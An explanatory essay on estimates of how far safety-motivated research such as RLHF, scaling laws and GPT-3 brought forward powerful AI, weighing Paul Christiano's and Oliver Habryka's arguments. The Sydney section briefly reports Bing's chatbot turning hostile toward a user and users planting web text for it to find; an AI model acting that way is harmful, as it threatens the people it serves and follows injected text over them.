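# How far safety-motivated work brought forward the arrival of powerful AI: the estimates and how they are made

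## What it means to say that work brought AI forward

Between 2017 and 2022, a small group of researchers who worried about the dangers of artificial intelligence also did some of the work that made it more capable. They helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, measured how language models improve with size, trained GPT-3 and founded the company Anthropic. Some of them, and some of their critics, have since guessed how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result. Powerful AI means AI able to transform the economy and science, which is roughly what people often call "transformative AI" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

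In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) guesses that his own work at OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT, brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A critic of Anthropic's founders thinks that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Other guesses, in weeks and months, fall between. The highest and lowest differ by a factor of several hundred, partly because the critic is estimating the effect of a whole company rather than one person, and on the arrival of a chatbot rather than powerful AI.

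### A date nobody can observe

Every estimate of how far work brought AI forward compares the date when something happens with the counterfactual date when it would have happened if certain people had not done certain work. The acceleration is the difference between the two dates.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a method in June 2017. If another group would have published an equivalent in June 2018, the laboratory accelerated the method by twelve months. If the other group was only two weeks behind, the laboratory accelerated it by two weeks, even though the work is just as good. The two cases differ in the work's replaceability, which is the degree to which others would have done the same or equivalent work, and how soon.

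The answer also depends on what the estimator imagines removing from history. If one researcher is removed, colleagues will probably fill the gap, but a whole team or company is harder to replace. The answers for separate people also can't simply be added together. A commenter on Christiano's essay gives the case of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each can claim the whole company as a counterfactual effect, so adding their claims counts the company twice.

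People in this debate often speak of work that "shortens timelines". A timeline is the expected time until powerful AI exists, so the phrase can confuse a change in forecasts with a change in when powerful AI arrives. If someone tries ChatGPT and moves her forecast from 2050 to 2035, the change reflects what she learned about AI, not how far ChatGPT moved the arrival date.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

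A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are the numbers that determine its output. Some of the work in dispute made these models bigger, and some made them do what people ask.

The method for making AI systems do what people ask began with video games and simulated robots. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn a high score, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write the score down. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (June 2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives the two clips numbers, r₁ and r₂, and predicts that a person will prefer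 clip 1 with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). This is 50 percent when the numbers are equal and about 73 percent when r₁ is one point higher. The researchers then trained the program to earn high numbers from the reward model. About an hour of people's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) included Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, together with Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind. They presented it as a step towards solving misalignment, the gap between what people value and what an AI system pursues. Christiano says he also had a tactical reason. Most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, and he wanted to get the basic method working so that research could start on the harder problems beyond it. He hoped to have a version for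 language models in the first half of 2018, but a team under Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI finished one in 2019.

Scaling laws are measured regularities that predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the error by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, if data and computation do not run short. Ten times the computation, used optimally, multiplies it by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. These gains are modest, but their regularity mattered more than their size because a laboratory could now estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

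Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the project and Amodei guided it. The reason they give today is again safety. In *Building Anthropic*, Anthropic's recorded conversation among its founders, one of them recalls that the scaling work took place inside the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought forecasting AI trends would get people to take both the team and the problem of safety seriously.

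In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. It was trained with roughly a hundred times the computation of its predecessor, GPT-2. Given a few examples of a task in its input, GPT-3 could often do the task without further training. Amodei designed and led the research, and Brown and Benjamin Mann did much of the engineering. The project used Kaplan and McCandlish's forecast that models would keep improving as they became much larger.

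Amodei says in the founders' conversation that the whole reason for scaling the models up was that smaller ones were not clever enough for RLHF. This is a recollection from people whose company now depends on both scaling and RLHF. Brown and colleagues give more ordinary reasons in their introduction, such as the cost of collecting labelled data for every new task. Christiano's history gives the recollection some support, since he and Irving regarded language models as the most important place to study RLHF. But "the whole reason" is still a strong claim for a project with 31 authors and several sponsors inside OpenAI.

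On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei was leaving and that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. The project became Anthropic, which raised $124 million in May 2021. That month, Anthropic (2021) listed GPT-3, scaling laws and learning from human preferences among its team's earlier work.

In a Fortune interview, *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei said he left because his group believed more firmly than most of OpenAI that more computing power would keep improving the models, and that computing power alone would not give a model its values. Anthropic's founders describe starting the company as a duty. One remembers being reluctant, partly because he was unsure that more AI laboratories would be good for the world.

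In November 2022, ChatGPT joined the two lines of work. Its training method came from a project that OpenAI's alignment team ran under Leike and Ryan Lowe. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate such answers. This step alone is supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative to RLHF at the time. Second, contractors ranked the model's answers to 33,000 requests, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Third, the language model was trained on 31,000 further requests, with the reward model scoring its answers.

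Raters judging how well models handled customers' requests preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The same training made GPT-3 somewhat worse on several standard language tests until the team adjusted the procedure. Whether RLHF counts as progress in capability therefore depends on whether "capability" means usefulness to a customer or underlying skill, and people who argue about RLHF's effect on timelines often use different meanings.

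OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods on conversations and free to use. The company's stated reason was that releasing systems step by step teaches it how to make the next one safer. The credits begin with John Schulman and include Leike and Lowe. People disagree about whether Schulman was motivated by safety. Oliver Habryka, who argued with Christiano in the comments under Christiano's essay, thinks concern for safety would have kept Schulman from the work if someone had stressed the commercial danger to him. Christiano doubts it, because he thinks Schulman wanted to make useful things. Anyone estimating the effect of "safety-motivated work" has to decide whether to count such cases, but few explain how they decide.

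### What came sooner

The work may have made a particular result or product appear sooner, such as RLHF, a model of GPT-3's size, or a chatbot that the public wants to use. Estimating how much sooner means asking who was close behind and what they were planning. The figure of at least a few years is an estimate of this kind, and it covers everything OpenAI did, including the work of people with no special interest in safety.

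The work may also have made rival laboratories take up the same line of research sooner. The natural evidence for this is lead time, the gap between one developer reaching a result and the next developer reaching it, but lead time can differ from the acceleration. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. If DeepMind would have built Gopher on the same day without GPT-3, then GPT-3 did not accelerate DeepMind at all, and the seven months measure only how much sooner somebody had such a model. But if DeepMind built Gopher because of GPT-3's example, the acceleration could be much longer than seven months, since DeepMind might otherwise have waited for years.

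Christiano's estimate of a few days refers to the arrival of powerful AI. People who want more time to prepare care most about this quantity, but it has the weakest evidence. Both the actual arrival date and the date without the work have to be forecast, whereas ChatGPT's actual release date is known. The difference between the two forecasts may be far smaller than the uncertainty in either.

To estimate how much earlier powerful AI arrives because a product came early, we need the pass-through, which is the fraction of the product's acceleration that carries over to powerful AI. If a product comes a year early, a pass-through of a tenth brings powerful AI forward by about five weeks, and a pass-through of a hundredth brings it forward by less than four days. The same work could therefore have brought a chatbot forward by a few years and powerful AI by a few days, but only if the pass-through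 were below one percent. Someone who accepts both figures needs to argue for so small a fraction, unless the figures describe different amounts of work, which is more plausible.

### How an early result could hasten a later one

A research paper contributes to powerful AI through other people's decisions. Other laboratories imitate its result, and executives and investors who had not been following the field notice it and pay for chips, data centres and staff. Some of the resulting work is progress towards powerful AI.

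Part of this sequence can happen inside one organisation. Anthropic's founders say in *Core Views on AI Safety* that the scaling laws helped to justify the effort to train GPT-3. The links outside the organisation are weaker. A rival may already have been pursuing the same approach, and investors who credit ChatGPT may have been about to spend the money anyway. New money may go into applications that do little for research, or its effect may be limited by a shortage of chips or skilled people that spending cannot quickly fix.

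Some links could also make the effect grow. A release that frightens a competitor can bring forward the competitor's own release, which puts pressure on the first company in turn. Other links could undo part of the effect. Christiano argues that holding back RLHF would have created an overhang, a stock of unused capacity that lets later progress go faster once someone exploits it. In his view, people would have underestimated the models for longer and then caught up abruptly, so some of the time gained by waiting would have been lost later.

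Estimators start at different points in this sequence. Those who measure lead time study the result and its imitators, where there are dates to check, but have to guess at every later step. In their dispute over ChatGPT, Christiano and Habryka start from the money and convert billions of dollars into weeks of acceleration. Christiano's estimate of a few days instead comes from directly judging his own share of the field's total progress. This avoids estimating each step but leaves others very little to check.

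## Estimating one's own share of progress: Paul Christiano's "few days"

Christiano gives his estimate in a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He added it long after publishing the essay, because readers had formed very different ideas of how much he thought his work mattered. The footnote covers his part in both RLHF and early language model training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and he calls his figures wild guesses. He thinks he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He guesses that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, perhaps bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. He thinks one could argue for higher or lower figures.

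In the essay itself, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He is more cautious in the footnote, where he grants that a few days is in some sense a big acceleration and that it would be wrong to write it off.

### From tenths of a percent to days

Christiano doesn't show how he got from a percentage to a number of days, but a simple multiplication connects them. Suppose the field moves at speed v without him and at v(1 + s) with him. In T days it then makes progress that would otherwise have taken T(1 + s) days, so his work saves

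s × T days.

The four years from 2017 to 2020 contain 1,461 days. If Christiano's share of progress over that period was 0.2 percent, he brought powerful AI forward by 2.9 days, and if it was 0.4 percent, by 5.8 days. "A few days" therefore corresponds to a share of a few tenths of a percent, and all the uncertainty is in that percentage.

His ranking provides a weak check on that percentage. If everyone's contributions add up to 100 percent, the person in eleventh place made at most an eleventh of the progress, because ten others made at least as much. That ceiling is 9 percent, or 133 days. Getting a narrower range requires an assumption about how quickly contributions fall off down the list. Suppose they fall in inverse proportion to rank, so that the second person contributes half as much as the first and the tenth person a tenth as much. In a field of 10,000 people, the shares are then:

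| Rank | Share of progress | Days saved over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 149 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 15 |
| 25 | 0.41% | 6 |
| 50 | 0.20% | 3 |
| 100 | 0.10% | 1.5 |

On this assumption, a share of a few tenths of a percent would rank Christiano between 25th and 50th, which fits his guess about his rank. Assuming a field of 100,000 people instead of 10,000 would reduce each share by only about a fifth. If all 10,000 people had contributed equally, each would have saved three and a half hours, so Christiano is crediting himself with 20 to 40 times the average contribution. But the rank and the percentage are both his own guesses, so their agreement shows only that the two guesses are consistent.

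### His reasons for expecting a small share

In the essay, Christiano gives a general argument that safety researchers contribute little to progress in capabilities. They are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed up that progress, and each additional person working at the same time adds less than the one before. He treats this as a starting expectation that the details of a particular case could overturn.

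The first reason depends on who counts as part of the field. A commenter on the essay objects that most machine learning researchers pursue small local improvements and give little thought to powerful AI. A team of ten is 0.1 percent of a field of 10,000, and 0.1 percent of four years is a day and a half. If only 1,000 of those people do work that matters for powerful AI, the team's share is 1 percent, or 15 days.

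The same commenter argues that capability research is easier than alignment research. Christiano replies that if it's easier, it's easier for everyone, so the safety researchers' share of the progress stays the same. That is a fair answer to the point about difficulty, but it leaves open how many researchers to count.

His second reason, that safety researchers weren't aiming for speed, fits the early experiments with simulated robots better than the work that followed. Whatever the researchers' motives, the later work produced things that an AI company needs. To apply RLHF to language models, Irving's team had to build a lot of infrastructure for running and scaling them, while OpenAI was also developing GPT-2. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it looked ready for products, and some of the team then began putting it into them.

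A small change to the formula accounts for the third reason, diminishing returns. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to total effort raised to a power λ between 0 and 1. Removing a small fraction f of the effort multiplies the speed by (1 − f)^λ, or roughly 1 − λf, so progress slows by a fraction of about λf.

If λ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 41 percent faster. Someone who supplies 0.6 percent of the effort then speeds up progress by 0.3 percent, which saves 4.4 days over the four years. Without diminishing returns, the same person would save 8.8 days. Christiano's few tenths of a percent is already an effect on the speed of progress, so discounting it for diminishing returns would count them twice.

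The formula also shows why his figure can't be used as an estimate for safety-motivated work as a whole. With the same λ, a group that supplied 5 percent of the field's effort would have brought progress forward by 37 days. Nobody has measured λ or the group's share, and Amodei, Irving, Leike and the others would each need a separate estimate based on their own work.

The argument from diminishing returns is weaker for RLHF than for most research, because so few people were working on it. The formula assumes that the people removed were average members of a large group. When hardly anyone else is working on something, the effect of removing them depends mainly on when someone would have replaced them. Christiano thinks others would have taken up RLHF once it mattered commercially.

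### When a few people or results matter most

Multiplying a share by a period works best when progress is the sum of many small contributions, and badly when contributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few of them account for much of the total. The table above already assumes a fairly heavy tail, but the real one could be heavier. If contributions are inversely proportional to the square of rank, the person ranked third saves 99 days and the person ranked thirtieth saves one. Estimating someone's contribution would then require knowing their rank quite precisely, but Christiano gives only a range from 11 to 100. Discussing ChatGPT in the comments, Habryka similarly says there is a decent chance of underestimating the largest effect, because such effects tend to be heavy-tailed.

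A second difficulty is that a result can change what other people work on. Suppose again that ten researchers in a field of 10,000 work for four years. Their own labour saves a day and a half. If their result also persuades 500 others in the field to switch to a line of research that is twice as productive, a year sooner than they otherwise would, the field gains an extra 5 percent of a year's progress, or 18 days. A calculation based on the team's own effort leaves out this gain, which is most of the effect.

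This matters for RLHF because the work was partly meant to persuade other researchers. In 2017 Christiano considered a cheaper experiment with an algorithm in place of the human judge. Amodei, his manager at the time, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. They wanted to redirect researchers towards alignment, but anyone hoping to build a useful product could learn from the same demonstration.

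Christiano may have allowed for this, since someone ranking the 100 people who most accelerated AI would naturally consider their influence as well as their labour, but he doesn't explain what he counted. He does say that he and Habryka persistently disagree about the history of technology, in which he gives more weight to fundamentals and Habryka gives more to chance. The 18 days in the example would shrink if Christiano is right, because some other result would soon have redirected the same people. If Habryka is right, a share of effort is a poor guide to the effect of any particular piece of work.

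### Whether he is a fair judge of his own work

Christiano knows the work better than almost anyone, but also has an obvious reason to think well of it. He says himself in the comments that it's reasonable to expect people to underestimate the risks of their own research, because they are attached to it and because the people least worried about a line of work are the most likely to take it up.

His relationship with OpenAI is another possible source of bias. He left in 2021 and joined the board of its nonprofit foundation in September 2026. In the comments on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), a reader asked whether he had promised not to disparage the company when he left. He answered that he had signed its standard agreement. He disputes a legal analysis of that agreement cited by another reader. He also said he owns no OpenAI shares.

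The agreement doesn't seem to have kept him from criticising the company. In 2022 he wrote that OpenAI had meaningfully accelerated AI and that this was a significant downside that it had not adequately considered. Safety-minded employees had objected to several of the decisions involved, and he linked the disagreement to many departures, though not directly to his own. He thought colleagues who argued that acceleration did little or no harm were wrong, probably in large part because of motivated reasoning. He added that if OpenAI were focused on the long-term future, it should not be releasing improved systems at all.

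In the same comment he said that OpenAI's critics on the forum LessWrong significantly overestimated the harm its acceleration had done so far. He gave no figure in days or months for the company as a whole. Calling OpenAI's acceleration "meaningful" is consistent with putting his own share at "a few days", because the company had many employees.

In the comments on the RLHF essay, Christiano also concedes that the big argument against safety-motivated researchers concerns their involvement in training language models rather than in RLHF. His estimate of a few days covers his own early work on language models but not what Amodei, Brown, Mann and others did to build GPT-3, so it leaves out most of the work he considers hardest to defend.

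### What a few days cost

Whether a few days matter depends on what people would have done with the time. In 2022 Christiano guessed that a full year of acceleration would reduce humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point. At that rate, four days would reduce it by less than about one chance in 9,000. This is a small share of the total risk but a large effect for one person's career, which may be why he calls the acceleration big while doubting it did much harm.

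He gives another reason for doubt in the footnote, where he argues that making the public notice AI a week earlier did no major harm, partly because people were doing so little work to reduce the risk in any week of 2018.

That argument depends on why safety work grows. If it grows in response to progress in AI, then bringing AI forward by a week also brings the safety work forward, and the world loses only a week near the beginning, when little safety work is being done. If it grows over time regardless of progress, as new people enter the field each year, the world loses the last week before powerful AI arrives, when far more people are working on the problem.

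Christiano has given reasons for both views. The essay supports the first, because he expects most of the effective safety work to come from people studying systems that are close to being dangerous. For the second, he observed in 2022 that the safety community had been growing independently of the wider interest in AI. Both views are probably partly right, which would make the lost week worth more than a week of 2018 and less than the final week.

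### What Christiano has said since

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano called his work on RLHF "mostly a case of acceleration", because he thought somebody would have developed the method eventually. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that RLHF had helped produce ChatGPT, which had drawn billions of dollars into AI. Christiano replied that alignment work significantly reduces the risk of an AI takeover before it speeds up AI by as much as a year. This is a judgment about whether such work is worthwhile, and it would hold whether the acceleration were several days or several months.

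He also spoke more frankly there about how alignment research speeds up AI. He said that getting AI to do what people want is part of making the technology work, and that people would not build systems that were too unreliable. Reliable systems therefore attract users and money, and the money pays for more research. A researcher's share of the field's effort doesn't measure that effect.

By 2026 Christiano thought powerful AI might be very close. When he joined OpenAI's board in September, he put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. Two months later he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He then told Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and that there was perhaps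 a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. He also wanted AI companies to pause work on better training algorithms until they can protect themselves against theft, though he admitted that few people share this view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

One of these forecasts is directly relevant to his estimate of a few days. In his personal statement on joining the board, Christiano wrote that once AI can fully automate AI research, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the years since 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That would be more than 18 times the average speed over those nine years.

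The formula s × T measures progress in days at the 2017 to 2020 pace. Without Christiano's work, others would have had four days of progress to make up. If they could have done this during the fast period, powerful AI would have arrived about five hours later. If the fast period could not have begun until they had done it, the delay would have been the full four days.

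## Would others have developed RLHF soon anyway?

The alternative to judging a researcher's share of progress is to estimate replaceability directly, meaning how long someone else would have taken to develop the method and what people would have used in the meantime.

Suppose that without the original researchers RLHF would have arrived w months later, and that until then the best substitute would have provided all but a fraction a of its benefit. The researchers then brought forward whatever depends on RLHF by roughly

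w × a.

If the wait is a year and the substitute is useless, a is 1 and the acceleration is the full year. If the substitute is four-fifths as good as RLHF, a is 0.2 and the acceleration is about ten weeks. If it is just as good, the acceleration is zero however long the wait.

A delay in developing RLHF would matter only once the method became useful. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, tried RLHF on an older kind of language model, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. If others had reached that point only in 2020, the research would have been three years behind, but products would probably not have been delayed, because language models were still too weak to sell as assistants.

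Christiano and Habryka argued about both quantities in early 2023, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Neither gave a figure for how long others would have taken to develop RLHF.

### Who else could have built it

Habryka's main evidence that others would have taken a long time to develop RLHF is that other companies hadn't built their own RLHF systems. The only exception he saw among laboratories pursuing capabilities was Anthropic, which he set aside because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He thought rivals had had a year and a half to act between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but the gap was 30 months, from May 2020 to November 2022, which makes their inaction more striking. However, OpenAI published its InstructGPT results only in early 2022, so a company that waited to see RLHF work on a model as large as GPT-3 had less than a year to copy it before ChatGPT's release.

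One other company, DeepMind, did have a dialogue model trained with RLHF. It described the model, Sparrow, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. But DeepMind researchers had helped to develop RLHF, and Irving, who co-wrote the Sparrow paper, had moved there from OpenAI. Sparrow therefore disproves Habryka's claim as he stated it, but it isn't the counterexample he asked for, an RLHF team without close ties to Christiano. Google's dialogue model LaMDA, which the company described in January 2022, did not use reinforcement learning.

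The wait might have been shorter because most of the components were already public. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier work by many researchers who used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation, story writing and other tasks, and they acknowledge that it influenced OpenAI's work with language models. InstructGPT used a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues had published in 2017. Someone starting late would have had to combine these components with a large model, paid raters and a supply of realistic requests, but would not have had to invent much.

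Christiano thinks Schulman would obviously have done RLHF "or something else equally good" anyway. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and Christiano credits his team with building ChatGPT. Habryka objects that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, which Christiano doubts.

Whatever his motives, Schulman is a good replacement for Christiano but not for safety-motivated researchers as a group. He co-authored the InstructGPT paper, so he had worked alongside the people who developed the method. Amodei led the work on GPT-3, whose success drew Schulman to language models. An estimate that assumes none of the safety-motivated work happened therefore also removes, or at least delays, Schulman's reason for moving to language models.

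Christiano also expected commercial interest to bring in others, and at least one outsider saw the value quickly. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a researcher's short note on the paper, predicted it would be a big deal and recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities.

Making a published method work is harder than seeing its value. *FLASK* (2023) compared Vicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters, with StableVicuna, a version that another team had trained further with RLHF. The extra training improved the model's logical thinking but made it worse at every other skill tested. The researchers suspected that the RLHF data was poorer than the conversations used to train Vicuna. OpenAI took years to build up good data, and a latecomer would have needed time to do so too.

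### How good the substitute was

Besides arguing that the wait for RLHF would have been short, Christiano wrote that imitation learning "works nearly as well" as RLHF. His main evidence was a pair of models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and highly scored answers from models, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF.

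Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement from RLHF. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could use it, it was designed for conversation, and the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come. In his view, a ChatGPT trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

RLHF seems to have added little underlying skill, judging by standard tests. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, performed about as well as text-davinci-002 on most language tasks and worse on two. *GPT-Fathom* (2023) compared text-davinci-003 with the base model for both and found it level or slightly worse on most tests except coding.

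But a company selling a chatbot also cares about how it responds when people try to make it misbehave. One commenter on Christiano's essay argued that average accuracy on ordinary test questions may be a poor measure of this. Another guessed that RLHF helps only modestly in producing good answers and much more in avoiding bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on how bad its worst answers are.

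Also, text-davinci-002 may not represent a world without RLHF. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI may have used different data for the two models, and that some of the highly rated answers that text-davinci-002 imitated may have come from a model already trained with RLHF, in which case part of its quality came from RLHF.

The InstructGPT paper offers a cleaner comparison, because Ouyang and colleagues started every version from GPT-3 and asked people to choose between the answers. These are the results for the largest model:

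| Alternative to InstructGPT | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a text that showed it how to follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on answers written by OpenAI's contractors | 73% |

The last row matters most because it compares RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. Raters chose the supervised model's answer only about one time in four, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two methods were equally good. So "nearly as well" overstates how well supervised fine-tuning did, at least in this experiment.

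Some of the other results support Christiano, who also thought that "hacky techniques" could fix many obvious problems. The introductory text in the second row came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best wording. That small effort reduced how often people preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's from 85 to 71 percent.

Better examples helped about as much as RLHF did. Raters preferred the supervised model to versions trained on the public collections FLAN and T0 about 70 and 73 percent of the time, respectively. Ouyang and colleagues explain that public collections contain many tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. A rival could therefore have closed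 much of the gap by collecting better examples, without reinforcement learning.

The RLHF model also used more human labour. Both models learned from the contractors' written answers, but only the RLHF model learned from their rankings too. A company that didn't know about RLHF would probably have spent the money for rankings on more written answers. The 73 percent figure therefore probably overstates RLHF's advantage over the best supervised model OpenAI could have made.

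Later research has found a larger advantage for reinforcement learning. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write long texts, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning. The supervised model scored 964 on the paper's writing test, and the other scored 1,221. With a stronger starting model, the supervised score rose by only 7 points, to 971, while the reinforcement learning score rose by 226, to 1,447. The researchers think the quality of the examples limits what supervised training can achieve, whereas reinforcement learning can keep improving a model beyond them.

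This fits Christiano's expectation that RLHF would matter more over time. It is weak evidence about 2022, when models were less capable, and it covers only one kind of task and one set of training examples. It also suggests that other laboratories would have developed RLHF sooner, because its growing advantage would have given them more reason to do so.

### Was Sydney a chatbot without RLHF?

In February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Users came to know it as Sydney. According to the encyclopedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*, Microsoft had used that codename since late 2020 for experiments in India with earlier models. The chatbot could become hostile, especially in long conversations. *AI #1*, a newsletter from that month, quotes its replies to a man who had published its instructions, including: "My rules are more important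 than not harming you".

Habryka thought Sydney might show what the industry would have had without RLHF. He relied on a theory from the pseudonymous writer Gwern in the comments on *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a collection of Sydney's alarming replies. Gwern proposed that Microsoft had received a version of GPT-4 without RLHF and had hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues. He argued that the company had too little time after ChatGPT's success to build an RLHF system. A Microsoft manager also did not clearly mention reinforcement learning in a long public description of the training, and Sydney tended to repeat itself, as models without fine-tuning do.

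Microsoft later confirmed that Bing used an early version of GPT-4. Gwern considered the rest of his theory confirmed too, partly because the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training. He may well be right, but "more training" doesn't have to mean RLHF, and Microsoft confirmed only which model Bing used.

Assuming Gwern was right, Habryka called Sydney "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF determined whether the product could be sold. In the formula, the value of a would then be close to 1. He also predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix the problem. Microsoft first limited the length of conversations. By 1 March, Mikhail Parakhin of the Bing team was listing "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" among the latest changes. This fit Habryka's prediction, but Microsoft changed several things at once and had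 kept the chatbot running throughout.

Christiano agreed with Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, but he thought the bad training itself explained Sydney's failures. He thought supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers could have produced something much better. Sydney repeated itself far more than text-davinci-002 or LaMDA, neither of which had RLHF, so the lack of RLHF can't by itself explain the repetition. Habryka found poor data a plausible cause but remained sceptical, and he offered to bet that Sydney would still fail far more catastrophically than ChatGPT if Microsoft used only more supervised training.

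Sydney also used a more powerful model than ChatGPT and could search the web during a conversation, which let users plant text for it to find. News stories about its strange behaviour could turn up in its searches and encourage more of it. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these differences contributed to the behaviour.

ChatGPT's success was also why Microsoft hurried. If supervised chatbots had been the best available, nobody would have been rushing to match ChatGPT, and Microsoft would have had more time to prepare its examples. Sydney is therefore better evidence of what happens when a company rushes than of what the industry would have sold without RLHF.

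Habryka also thinks that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was stopping them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF made this much easier. Google's LaMDA is some evidence for this. It was a capable dialogue model by early 2022, but Google offered the public only limited tests of it that year. If Google held back because it feared what LaMDA might say, a method for controlling the model's answers could bring its release forward even without making it more capable. Christiano thinks earlier chatbots failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker than ChatGPT's.

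### From a wait to an acceleration

Habryka attributes at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which is part of his case that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion in extra AI investment. Christiano thinks a ChatGPT trained only with supervised learning would have had a very similar effect, which suggests that RLHF's share was something like a tenth. For illustration, suppose others would have taken six months to develop RLHF on Christiano's view and two years on Habryka's. Multiplying each delay by RLHF's share, with Habryka's share set at half, implies that RLHF brought a successful chatbot forward by 18 days on Christiano's assumptions and by a year on Habryka's. These results differ by a factor of twenty because the delays differ by a factor of four and the shares by a factor of five.

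It is hard to argue both that others would have taken a long time to develop RLHF and that the alternatives were poor. If supervised fine-tuning was so bad that nobody could sell a chatbot without RLHF, companies had a strong reason to look for something better and should have found it soon. If nobody was looking, the most likely explanation is that the alternatives were good enough. Christiano says that without RLHF, hackier methods would most likely have worked just as well. Habryka remembers him making a similar argument before ChatGPT, that if a lack of RLHF were holding back commercial use, more people interested in capabilities would already have been working on it.

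That argument depends on companies recognising valuable methods. RLHF is a poor example of this, since OpenAI published a version for language models in 2019 and its competitors made little use of it for the next three years. Some of them lacked a model good enough to benefit from it, but Google had one.

A wait of about a year and a value of *a* between a fifth and a third seem to fit this evidence best, which would mean that RLHF brought a chatbot like ChatGPT forward by about ten to seventeen weeks. This is a rough guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. It covers the work of everyone who developed RLHF at OpenAI, not just Christiano's, and it is about a product rather than powerful AI.

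### Whether replaceable work is pointless

One commenter on Christiano's essay argued that his work did neither harm nor good if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and otherwise did harm by making AI more capable.

Christiano rejects both halves of the commenter's argument. He replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that in most of science and engineering this is the main effect anything has. The commenter's reasoning would also imply that scaling up language models had no effect on powerful AI, since someone would eventually have done it for other reasons. And if nobody else would have developed RLHF, one would still have to weigh its harm against its benefits.

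Replaceable work usually has some effect, because the replacement takes time to arrive. But that delay applies to harms as well as benefits. If RLHF arrived a year early, both safety researchers and companies gained a year with it. Habryka complains that people he argued with before ChatGPT were inconsistent, because they said their work on RLHF mattered since nobody else was likely to do it, but denied that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

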